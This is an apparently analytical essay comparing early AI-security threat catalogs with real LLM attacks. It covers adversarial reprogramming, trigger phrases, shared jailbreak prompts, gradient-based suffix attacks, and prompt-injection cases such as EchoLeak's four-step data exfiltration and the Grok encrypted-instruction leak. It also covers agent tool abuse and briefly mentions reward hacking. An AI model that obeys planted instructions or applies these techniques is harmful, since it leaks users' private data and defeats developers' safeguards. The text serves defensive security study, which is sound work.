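Microsoft's sixth failure mode, reprogramming, comes from the paper by Elsayed and colleagues. The attacker wants the model to correctly perform a task its developer never trained it for, rather than to give a wrong answer as in ordinary evasion.

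The experiments used six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For the simplest task, Elsayed and colleagues placed a 36-by-36-pixel picture containing one to ten squares at the center of a much larger image. They filled the surrounding frame with a fixed pattern of pixels, which they called the adversarial program. They also assigned new meanings to the classifier's first ten labels, so that "white shark", for instance, meant three squares. To find the pattern, they solved

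minimize −log Pr(h(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖²

where X is the small picture padded to full size, P is the program, W is the set of numbers that defines P, and h(y) is the label assigned to the correct answer y. The last term keeps the numbers in W small, so that the program also works on pictures outside its training set.

The reprogrammed classifiers counted squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy on 100,000 test images. With other programs, they recognized handwritten digits with at least 95% accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten new categories with 59% to 69% accuracy. Adversarial training, a common defense in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, hardly helped. A classifier trained this way still recognized 97.5% of the digits after reprogramming. A company that had prepared for adversarial examples, the first item on Microsoft's list, could therefore have remained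 exposed to reprogramming, the sixth.

Reprogramming is close to jailbreaking in purpose. More than four years before ChatGPT, Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers might turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots, or use a service for "a task which violates the code of ethics of system providers". Many jailbreaks fit that description well. Siva Kumar and colleagues left most of the warning out of their catalog, including the point about ethics. They kept the square-counting experiment and a scenario in which an attacker gets a photo service to solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. An engineer reading the entry would therefore probably have worried about stolen computing power.

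The mechanism is less similar to jailbreaking. Elsayed and colleagues assumed full access to the model's parameters and needed up to 300,000 optimization steps to find a program. More importantly, the idea of a task outside the model's purpose stops being useful once the model is general. A linear model cannot be reprogrammed in this way, because the program would only add a constant to its output. The program has to change how the model processes the rest of the input. In an LLM, any ordinary instruction does this as part of the model's intended use. A chatbot that writes a phishing email is doing a task it was built for, but the attacker has overcome its refusal to do so. The classifiers of 2018 were not trained to refuse requests.

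### Trigger phrases for GPT-2

Text is harder to attack with gradients than images are, because a pixel's brightness can be changed slightly, but a word can only be swapped for another word. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses gradients only to suggest replacements. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. The gradient with respect to those numbers gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if the token were replaced with any other in the vocabulary. The search starts from a filler phrase, tries the most promising replacements at each position and keeps the best.

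They wanted a phrase that would work on any input, so they minimized the average loss over a whole set of texts:

minimize over t the average of L(target, f(t; x)) over inputs x

where t is the trigger phrase and f(t; x) is the model's output when t comes before x. Three nonsensical words in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

The experiment on GPT-2 is the most relevant. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements as targets and searched for a phrase that made such text more likely. They found a six-token trigger using the 117-million-parameter version, and 63% of 100 samples from that model contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger had a 58% rate on the 345-million-parameter version, which they had not used in the search.

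The trigger made a language model write offensive text on demand, and it also worked on a larger model. But it differed from a jailbreak in two ways. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so the trigger had no safeguard to defeat. The trigger also steered the model toward a type of content regardless of what the user wrote, whereas a person using a jailbreak wants an answer to a particular request.

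Wallace and colleagues were right about how such attacks would spread. They pointed out that a universal trigger makes attacks easier because anyone can use it once one person has found it. Microsoft published its list three months later without citing their paper. The 2020 Threat Matrix included a later attack that Wallace helped carry out, in which altered inputs made commercial translation services drop sentences or produce vulgar text.

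### What people typed into chatbots

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early evidence on real jailbreaks. Its dataset contains 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks, based mainly on labels from the people who shared them. To check the labels, three reviewers independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

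Of the 803 accounts that shared at least one jailbreak, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks appeared on prompt-sharing websites, where anyone could copy them.

The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Their writers invented characters for the model to play, claimed special privileges, set up fictional situations or told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and often combined several of these in one prompt. The writers were trying to persuade the model and had no reason to keep the change small, so their prompts do not look like solutions to the smallest-change problem.

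Shen and colleagues then tested the prompts on six LLMs, using questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model answers a question it should refuse. Five prompts reached 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI responded with an update on November 6, 2023, after which about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10%. But the most effective prompts still had a success rate of 48%, which rose to 78% when the researchers changed 5% of the words and to 86% when they changed 10%.

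These rates measure how often models broke the rules, which covered much more than dangerous material. Averaged across the six models, attacks succeeded most often for political lobbying (86%), legal opinions (79%) and pornography (76%). A chatbot that gives a legal opinion against its developer's policy has been jailbroken, but it may not have caused any harm.

A shared prompt also does not count as a malicious incident. Many of the 803 accounts may have belonged to people who were curious, bored or annoyed by refusals. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study of how 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks. Such studies help show who can write jailbreaks, but they provide little evidence about who uses them to do harm.

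Evidence of criminal use is less detailed. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services built on public LLMs. MITRE rates LLM jailbreaking "Realized" in the July 2026 *ATLAS* data file, meaning it counts the attack as having happened. The rating does not measure how much harm jailbreaking added to what criminals could have done without it.

Some criminals don't need a jailbreak. Dolly, an early open model, answered 86% of the forbidden questions in Shen's tests without one. MITRE also notes that people modify the parameters of open models so that they stop refusing requests, then share the modified models on public sites. If such a model does a task well enough, downloading it is simpler than jailbreaking a commercial chatbot. Jailbreaks matter most to someone who needs the abilities of a model that only its developer can run.

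### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Jailbreaks written by hand fit a criticism that security practitioners were already making of the research. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022), a position paper posted a month after ChatGPT's release, argued that real attackers use simple tactics and that companies had therefore given defenses against adversarial machine learning a low priority.

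In slides for a February 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. They then obtained data from a working detector of phishing websites, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing samples in July 2022 alone. Most of these samples were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers closely examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

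They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. A criminal who pays for working hours might therefore prefer the third-placed team's approach, even though a researcher who counts only queries would prefer the winners'.

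The academic literature mostly ignored that kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

The evidence is good for phishing detectors but does not prove the general claim, because incident databases rarely record how an attacker made an input and one company's detector is a narrow sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this in their closing slide, where they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers have repeated the claim without adding much support. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions, but cites Apruzzese for the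 absence of real cases.

MITRE's ATLAS seems to provide independent confirmation. MITRE rates manual modification of inputs as Realized, but white-box optimization, black-box optimization and transfer from a substitute model as only Demonstrated.

These ratings don't directly cover LLMs, however, because MITRE applies all four entries only to predictive AI. Its separate jailbreak entry, added in October 2023, covers role play, fiction, encoded text and algorithmic search, so one hand-written jailbreak in a real incident would be enough for MITRE to rate the whole entry Realized. ATLAS therefore supports Apruzzese's argument for malware scanners and face recognition but doesn't show whether it holds for chatbots.

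### Automated suffixes, and how well they transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) provided the main counterargument. It showed that attackers could use gradients to generate jailbreaks automatically, and that some of these worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the researchers had never seen.

Their method leaves the forbidden request as it is and adds a string of tokens, the suffix, after it. The search adjusts the suffix to minimize

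L = −log p(target | request + suffix)

where the target is an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will usually carry on. At each step, gradients suggest promising replacements for every token in the suffix, and the program tests a random selection of them and keeps the best. To get a suffix that works widely, Zou and colleagues optimized it on many requests and several open models at once. This is recognizably the 2019 trigger search with a new target, and Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, describe it as an adaptation of Wallace's procedure.

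The method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from Vicuna, an open model that the researchers used in the search. On commercial models, its success rate reached 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% for Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the rates were high on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna served the same purpose as the copy of Proofpoint's filter, but the researchers didn't have to build it because its developers had already released it for free.

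Later tests found much less reliable transfer. Meade and colleagues repeated the search and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. The suffixes did badly against open models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, as in learning from human feedback. Even searching directly on one such model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. However, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites a study by Niloy and colleagues that reported high success on both Llama 2 and GPT-4.

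| Test | Model attacked | Were its own gradients used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No | Up to 84% success |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude | No | 2.1% success |
| Meade and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | Little transfer |
| Meade and colleagues | Llama 2 chat model, 13 billion parameters | Yes | 4-point average rise in harmful answers |
| Niloy and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | 65.1% success |
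| Niloy and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Yes | 92.4% success |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. Zou and colleagues checked responses for particular strings of text, while Meade and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer was harmful, which is stricter about replies that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. Meade and colleagues also removed near-duplicate requests from the test set. OpenAI may have blocked known suffixes between the two studies, since Zou's group had warned the major developers before publishing. A suffix made on open models can work on a deployed LLM, but may not do so reliably.

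That shows what attackers could do, but researchers contradict each other in passing about whether criminals actually do it. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes gradient-based suffixes as "not really used in practice". *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defense against such suffixes, says that in practice they require few resources and transfer strongly between models. Neither remark is based on a count of real attacks.

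The absence of reports is fairly good evidence that attackers aren't using the original suffixes, because a company that logs its users' prompts could easily spot such obvious gibberish. It is weaker evidence about newer methods that optimize for fluent text. Attackers also compute the gradients on their own machines, so a provider sees only the finished prompt. Someone who copies a suffix from a website is using the result of another person's gradient computation without doing any themselves.

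Attackers can now automate jailbreaking without gradients by having a second LLM write a prompt, read the target's reply and revise the attempt. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that one such method, which grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, matched the success of suffix search with far fewer queries. This gives most criminals even less reason to learn suffix optimization. Apruzzese's claim about gradients may well hold up, even if attackers automate their trial and error.

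### Goal, method and attacker

The catalogs loosely covered the goal of a jailbreak. Microsoft's reprogramming entry describes getting a model to do something its creator did not intend, and its source paper mentions breaking the provider's ethical rules. But an engineer who acted on the entry in 2021 would have checked whether outsiders could use the model for unrelated tasks. The entry does not suggest testing whether users could get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

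The catalogs covered hand-written jailbreaks loosely. The wording of the perturbation entry fits them, but its examples involve small changes to images, speech and text for translation. The ATLAS entry on manual trial and error, dated May 2021, is closer, but even its current text is about altering the features that a model relies on and doesn't mention role play or persuasion. The catalogs covered optimized suffixes more directly, since the NIST draft described the substitute-model method in 2019. Researchers later used that method on commercial LLMs, but no malicious incident with such a suffix is known. The attack therefore counts as not yet realized, though an attack prepared offline is hard to recognize.

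Microsoft and ENISA both anticipated the kind of attacker who copies a jailbreak from a prompt-sharing website. Microsoft noted that perturbation and reprogramming don't require breaking access rules, so any customer could try them, and ENISA listed unskilled people using other people's tools. The academic surveys predicted this attacker less well because they focused mostly on attackers who could solve an optimization problem.

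## Prompt injection: the attack the catalogs did not name

Prompt injection targets the application built around a model, whereas a jailbreak tries to get past the model's training. The attacker supplies text that the application should treat as data, such as a sentence to translate or a web page to summarize, and the model follows it as an instruction. The instruction may be harmless in itself. In the example that made the attack famous, GPT-3 followed an instruction to print a taunt instead of a French translation, a request no developer had trained it to refuse.

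An attacker can type the injected text into the application (direct injection) or leave it in a web page, email or file that the application later reads while handling another user's request (indirect injection).

### One sequence for instructions and data

Take an assistant that answers questions about a user's email. For each question, the application builds a prompt by joining pieces of text end to end:

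p = s + u + d

Here s is the developer's instructions, u is the user's request and d is outside text, such as the emails that the application has fetched. The application converts the prompt p into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts a reply from the whole sequence. Nothing in the sequence reliably shows that the model should follow instructions in s and u but not those in d. The wording usually provides clues, since most emails don't look like a developer's instructions, and training can make a model rely on those clues. But an attacker who writes part of d can fake them.

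Developers can put special characters around outside text to separate it from instructions, but those characters are part of the same sequence as the text. MITRE lists discovering them as an attack technique because an attacker who knows them can use them to confuse the model. The security researcher Ariel Fogel told a conference in June 2026 that LLMs still had no reliable way to enforce these boundaries (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

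An attacker who evades a spam filter writes the whole input and hopes for a wrong label. In indirect injection, the attacker writes only part of d, usually without seeing s or u, and wants the model to carry out a particular task. The attacker's problem is roughly

find d such that f(s + u + d) performs the attacker's task for most likely s and u

Prompt injection resembles the trigger phrases that Wallace and colleagues searched for, which were meant to work in front of any text. They needed gradients to find those phrases, while most injections are ordinary sentences. A company can ban an account that keeps sending adversarial images, but in an indirect injection the account belongs to a legitimate user, who is also the likely victim.

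#### Why the database fix doesn't carry over

Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared prompt injection to SQL injection, a classic weakness of websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a programmer builds a command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor enters in a form, a visitor who enters a command instead of a name may be able to delete a table. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never reads the data as a command.

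Willison hoped that LLM providers could offer the same separation. OpenAI already had a model that accepted an instruction and an input in separate fields, but attackers could still inject instructions through the input field. In April 2023 Willison added that true separation looked extremely difficult and perhaps impossible with the LLM designs of the time.

Two other proposed defenses had obvious flaws. One was to put the data in quotation marks, but an attacker could write text that imitated the end of the quotation. The other was to have a second LLM check for injections, but that model must also read the attacker's text, which can include instructions for it. The problem was still open four years later, when Google's security team wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) that it is "not the kind of technical problem you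 'solve' and move on."

### From a private email to an ATLAS entry

The earliest documented report of prompt injection was a private email that Jon Cefalu of the AI security company Preamble sent to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble released the correspondence that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). In a reader comment under Schneier (2022), *prompt injection extraction attacks against ai systems*, Cefalu said the company released it then because the attack was in the news and people had begun using it. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), a December account from the security firm NCC Group, also credits Cefalu with the first report.

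The idea soon became public. On May 13, 2022, a Twitter user asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" could do to GPT-3 services what SQL injection does to databases. It seems to have drawn little attention until September 11, when Riley Goodside posted the translation example on Twitter. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, apparently without knowing of the May tweet, and later credited the user who wrote it with coining the term.

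These early examples were direct injections. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues published *Not What You've Signed Up For*, the first systematic account of indirect injection. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text, an attacker can use that text to control someone else's assistant remotely. The harms they described included data theft and injections that spread from one system to another. MITRE added prompt injection to ATLAS, with direct and indirect sub-techniques, on October 25, 2023.

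| Date | Event | Days until the ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2022 | Preamble reports the flaw to OpenAI | 540 |
| May 13, 2022 | A Twitter user coins the term | 530 |
| September 11, 2022 | Goodside demonstrates the attack in public | 409 |
| February 23, 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe indirect injection | 244 |

MITRE lists techniques after someone has shown that they work, so some delay was inevitable, but ATLAS had no entry for prompt injection during almost all of ChatGPT's first eleven months. The original ATLAS entries, dated May 13, 2021, came 355 days before Preamble's email. The kind of application at risk existed by then, because OpenAI had let outside developers build on GPT-3 since June 2020.

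Willison reports that a recruitment startup released a bot on September 15, 2022 that used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. Within days, Twitter users told the bot to ignore its instructions, and it revealed those instructions and threatened to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database includes the episode.

The Threat Matrix classed Tay as a poisoning case. An engineer who had studied Tay would have made sure that a new bot did not learn from strangers. That precaution would not have protected the recruitment bot, because a single tweet was enough to redirect it without any training.

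In their workshop paper *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), Perez and Ribeiro studied the two attacks that people used against the bot. They called these goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task, and prompt leaking, which reveals its instructions. They concluded that even people with little skill could do both to GPT-3 with simple handwritten inputs.

### EchoLeak: from an email to leaked data

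An absurd tweet embarrasses a company, but the same flaw can expose private data when the application has access to it. The best-known case is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions, but they read like advice to the recipient and never mention an AI system, which helped them get past Microsoft's injection filter.
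2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot searches the mailbox, finds the email and adds it to the prompt along with other company material.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes a reply containing the address of an image, with private information from the prompt inside the address.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The request carries the private information to the attacker.

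The employee does not have to click anything or even open the email. In Copilot, browsers normally block images from unapproved sites, so Aim's researchers routed the request through one of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers, so EchoLeak was a demonstration against a live product.

MITRE had added the image trick to ATLAS on April 15, 2025, about two months before the disclosure. Knowing the last step would have helped a defender even without a way to prevent injection, because blocking outside images in an application prevents that step.

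Researchers have kept finding other ways to extract user data. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa. Utevsky put encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them. It put the user's personal data into what looked like another decryption key and sent it to a web address the attacker controlled. Filters that scan the page as plain text miss the instructions because the filters don't decrypt anything. Adversa reported the problem in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data in August.

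Willison calls the conditions behind such leaks the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta recommends a "rule of two", under which developers allow an agent at most two of the three in a session unless a human approves. Copilot had all three in EchoLeak, although loading a picture may not have looked like communication. Fogel considers both ideas useful for limiting damage but told the June conference that some attacks work with only two of the conditions.

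### Fifteen thousand injections on the web

EchoLeak and the Grok attack show that attackers can steal data by planting text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search for planted text in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers scanned 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 telltale phrases and found 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches, partly in groups of similar cases, and identified 12,075 as instructions meant for AI systems. These appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

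Two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. Khodayari and colleagues sorted these by apparent aim:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
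| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Only 13 injections, or fewer than one in a thousand, tried to extract data. Nine asked for the system's instructions and four for other secrets. Another 157, which the table counts under disruption, contained commands such as one to delete a database table.

Most of the injections came from website operators who want to keep AI companies' crawlers away. Operators wrote 81% of those in Common Crawl, and the most common template tells the model to return random numbers. Counting every injection as an attack would therefore greatly exaggerate the amount of crime.

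Few of these injections work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure preserved, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. This fits how the attack works, because the structure can show, for example, that a sentence came from a hidden comment, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue.

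Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl that found pranks, attempts to get businesses recommended, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them apparently experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

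The security firm Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools. Shared templates are weak evidence of that on their own, because website owners who copy a popular snippet would produce the same pattern. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95% of all injections.

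These searches are good evidence that the public web isn't full of serious injections, but much weaker evidence about targeted attacks. Both relied on known phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid, and neither covered private email, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive.

### Scammers, litigants and a cloud provider

Reports from the second half of 2026 describe people who planted instructions for their own purposes.

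| Case | Who planted the text | What it asked for | Known effect on a deployed LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake software documentation | Scammers | A $3 payment in cryptocurrency | None |
| Fake DeBank website | Scammers | A top ranking for the fake site | None |
| Connecticut court filing | A man suing a company | Agreement with his filing | None, as the court used no AI |
| Brazilian court filing | Lawyers | Superficial legal scrutiny | The court's AI flagged the text |
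| Alibaba Cloud error messages | The cloud provider | Details of the user's computer and AI agent | None |

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two scams that the security company Zscaler discovered. In the first, a page posing as the documentation for a programming library told AI agents that they had to buy a license key to fix an error. The scammers had pushed the page up in search results so that agents would find it. When Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 models, four made the payment. In the second, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models accepted the site as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real one for comparison.

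The scammers clearly wanted money, so the payment scheme qualifies as a malicious incident even without a known victim. The attempt also took little effort, because they added the hidden text for agents to an ordinary scam page that tried to cheat human programmers.

The Connecticut case is weaker evidence because there was no LLM to attack. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a man representing himself hid instructions in tiny white type, and a court employee noticed odd white space in the document. The man said he was auditing the court's systems, but the judge sanctioned him, and he lost the right to file electronically (SC Media, *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection*, 2026). The Brazilian attempt did involve a working system. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt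 injection* reports that the system detected the hidden text and the lawyers paid $16,000 in fines.

Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider, is harder to classify. In early December 2026, a developer found that ordinary requests through the company's official tool returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to send information, including the user's login name and email address, the agent's model and the instructions it was working under. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) found no evidence that any agent had sent the data. Alibaba Cloud called the messages a defense against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them as prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could trigger the message with a single request.

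If the company's explanation is true, this was a clumsy security measure rather than a malicious act. It was still technically an indirect injection, and it came from a service the agent had good reason to trust, so a rule that agents read only reputable sources would not have stopped it.

These attacks may get worse. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence that criminals are interested, but it does not establish that anyone has used the tools successfully.

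#### MITRE's ratings

In its July 2026 data file, MITRE rates direct injection Realized and indirect injection only Demonstrated. The second rating looks too cautious, since the payment scam seems to qualify as Realized unless an incident requires a victim. The rating may be out of date, because MITRE last modified the entry on May 27, 2026, before Zscaler's findings and the later cases. Some caution is still warranted, because no public case is known in which a criminal's planted text made a deployed LLM hand over private data.

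MITRE's rating for extracting an LLM's developer instructions is harder to defend. It is Feasible, the lowest level, even though Twitter users extracted the recruitment bot's instructions in September 2022. OWASP's incident data also contain few prompt injections, and it is unclear why. A missing or low rating is therefore poor evidence that nobody has carried out an attack.

### Two readings of "modifies a query"

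Microsoft's 2019 list describes a perturbation attack as one in which the attacker modifies a query to get a desired response. Direct injection fits this description well, because the attacker words a query to get a particular response and, as Microsoft's entry notes, needs only an ordinary customer's access.

The early history supports this generous reading. Preamble first found prompt injection in classification tasks, where a successful injection can produce a wrong label, just as evasion does. Its paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, uses the catalogs' vocabulary to describe the attack.

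On a strict reading, the entry fails to predict prompt injection, because its examples would have led an engineer to test only small changes to inputs. Goodside exploited the way the application joined strings, which those tests would not examine. A model could be perfectly robust to small changes and still obey a clearly worded instruction in the wrong part of the prompt.

Indirect injection doesn't fit even the entry's loose wording, because the user writes the query and the attacker changes only a document the model reads. The entry would fit if "query" meant the entire prompt, but then it would cover nearly anything that can go wrong while a model is in use.

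Another item on Microsoft's list, the adversarial example in the physical domain, is closer to indirect injection in how it reaches the target. The attacker places a misleading object in the world and waits for someone else's system to see it, much as an indirect injector does with a web page. However, the result is still a wrong label. With hindsight, a reader could combine this delivery method with the new task in adversarial reprogramming and arrive at something like indirect injection, but nothing in the list suggested combining them.

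The Berryville group's short entry on API encoding came closest to identifying the cause of prompt injection, because it warned against mixing data and commands. An engineer building on GPT-3 who took the warning seriously might have asked what would happen if a customer's text contained an instruction. But the entry doesn't mention models that follow instructions in ordinary language, and most readers would have checked the format of their API calls instead.

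The catalogs covered direct injection loosely. Microsoft's list omits indirect injection, and Berryville's few lines cover it loosely at best. Neither type of injection counts toward strict recall.

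## Tool abuse: when the model can act

A successful prompt injection can do only as much harm as the application allows. Goodside's injection made GPT-3 print a taunt, because the application could only print text. The same trick is more dangerous against an agent, which is an LLM that can use tools to do things like send email, run code or change files. Tool abuse means getting an agent to use those tools for the attacker's purposes. The damage depends mostly on which tools the agent has and whose permissions it uses.

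### From labels to actions

A classifier's output can also trigger actions, as when a spam filter's label decides whether a message reaches the inbox. But the developer fixes in advance what each label triggers, so an attacker who fools a classifier with k labels can cause at most k − 1 wrong outcomes, or just one for a spam filter. An agent composes its actions as it runs, and with an unrestricted email tool it can send any text to any address.

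The model itself only writes text. The application puts a description of each tool in the prompt, and the model requests a tool by writing its name and the values to give it, such as an address and a message. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt:

p_(t+1) = p_t + a_t + r_t

where p_t is the prompt at step t, a_t is the model's request and r_t is the result. The model continues from the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer or the application stops it.

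An attack follows the same route:

1. The attacker influences the agent, usually by planting instructions in something it will read.
2. The model requests a tool, and the application runs it with the user's permissions or those of an account created for the agent.
3. The tool does the harm, for instance by sending out a private file or deleting records.

Password and permission checks don't flag the last two steps, because the mail server receives a valid request from an account authorized to send mail. Tool results also become part of the prompt, so a harmless first request, such as opening a web page, can bring in the instructions that lead to a harmful second one.

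### A compiler that wrote over the bills

Security engineers have called this the confused deputy problem since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for debugging notes, and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

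Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. If P(x) is the set of actions that x has permission to take, the attack needs an action a such that

a ∉ P(attacker) and a ∈ P(deputy)

and some way for the attacker to make the deputy choose a.

No simple patch worked. The compiler could have refused to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the engineers would have had to update the check whenever they added one. Blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with legitimate access. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the program an extra permission. A company makes the same kind of change when it connects an existing chatbot to a mailbox.

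Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, tokens that identify an object and grant the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. Similarly, an email agent might receive only the right to reply within one conversation. An injected instruction to forward the conversation to a stranger would then fail even if the model tried to follow it.

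LLM agents are harder to protect than the compiler was. The customer could only mislead the compiler about a file, while injected text can replace an agent's whole task. An LLM also cannot reliably tell whose authority it is acting on, so the surrounding code has to keep track. Even narrow permissions can be dangerous when the task itself is risky. An agent that pays invoices must be able to send money, so an attacker can steal it just by changing the payee.

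### Acting systems in the early catalogs

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning came closest to this problem because it wanted to understand "the impact of including an ML system as part of a larger design." One of the system-wide risks is overconfidence, because people who treat a model's output as reliable are less likely to notice an attack. Another is error propagation, in which a model's mistakes spread through a larger decision process in ways that tests of the model alone would not reveal. The group also listed seven risks concerning outputs, including direct tampering with them.

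An engineer who took these entries seriously in 2021 would have asked what the rest of the system did with a wrong answer. That question is also a good one for agents, but many developers evidently still don't ask it. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists passing model outputs straight into other systems without validation among today's common failures. But the Berryville entries describe an output as information that another part of the system uses. They don't cover checking what a model could do with a user's password or access to a mailbox.

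Microsoft's 2019 list includes machines that take actions, but only among its unintentional failures. One is reward hacking, in which a system trained by trial and error finds an unintended way to score well. Another is side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase while crossing a room. None of the eleven intentional failure modes describes an outsider directing such a machine.

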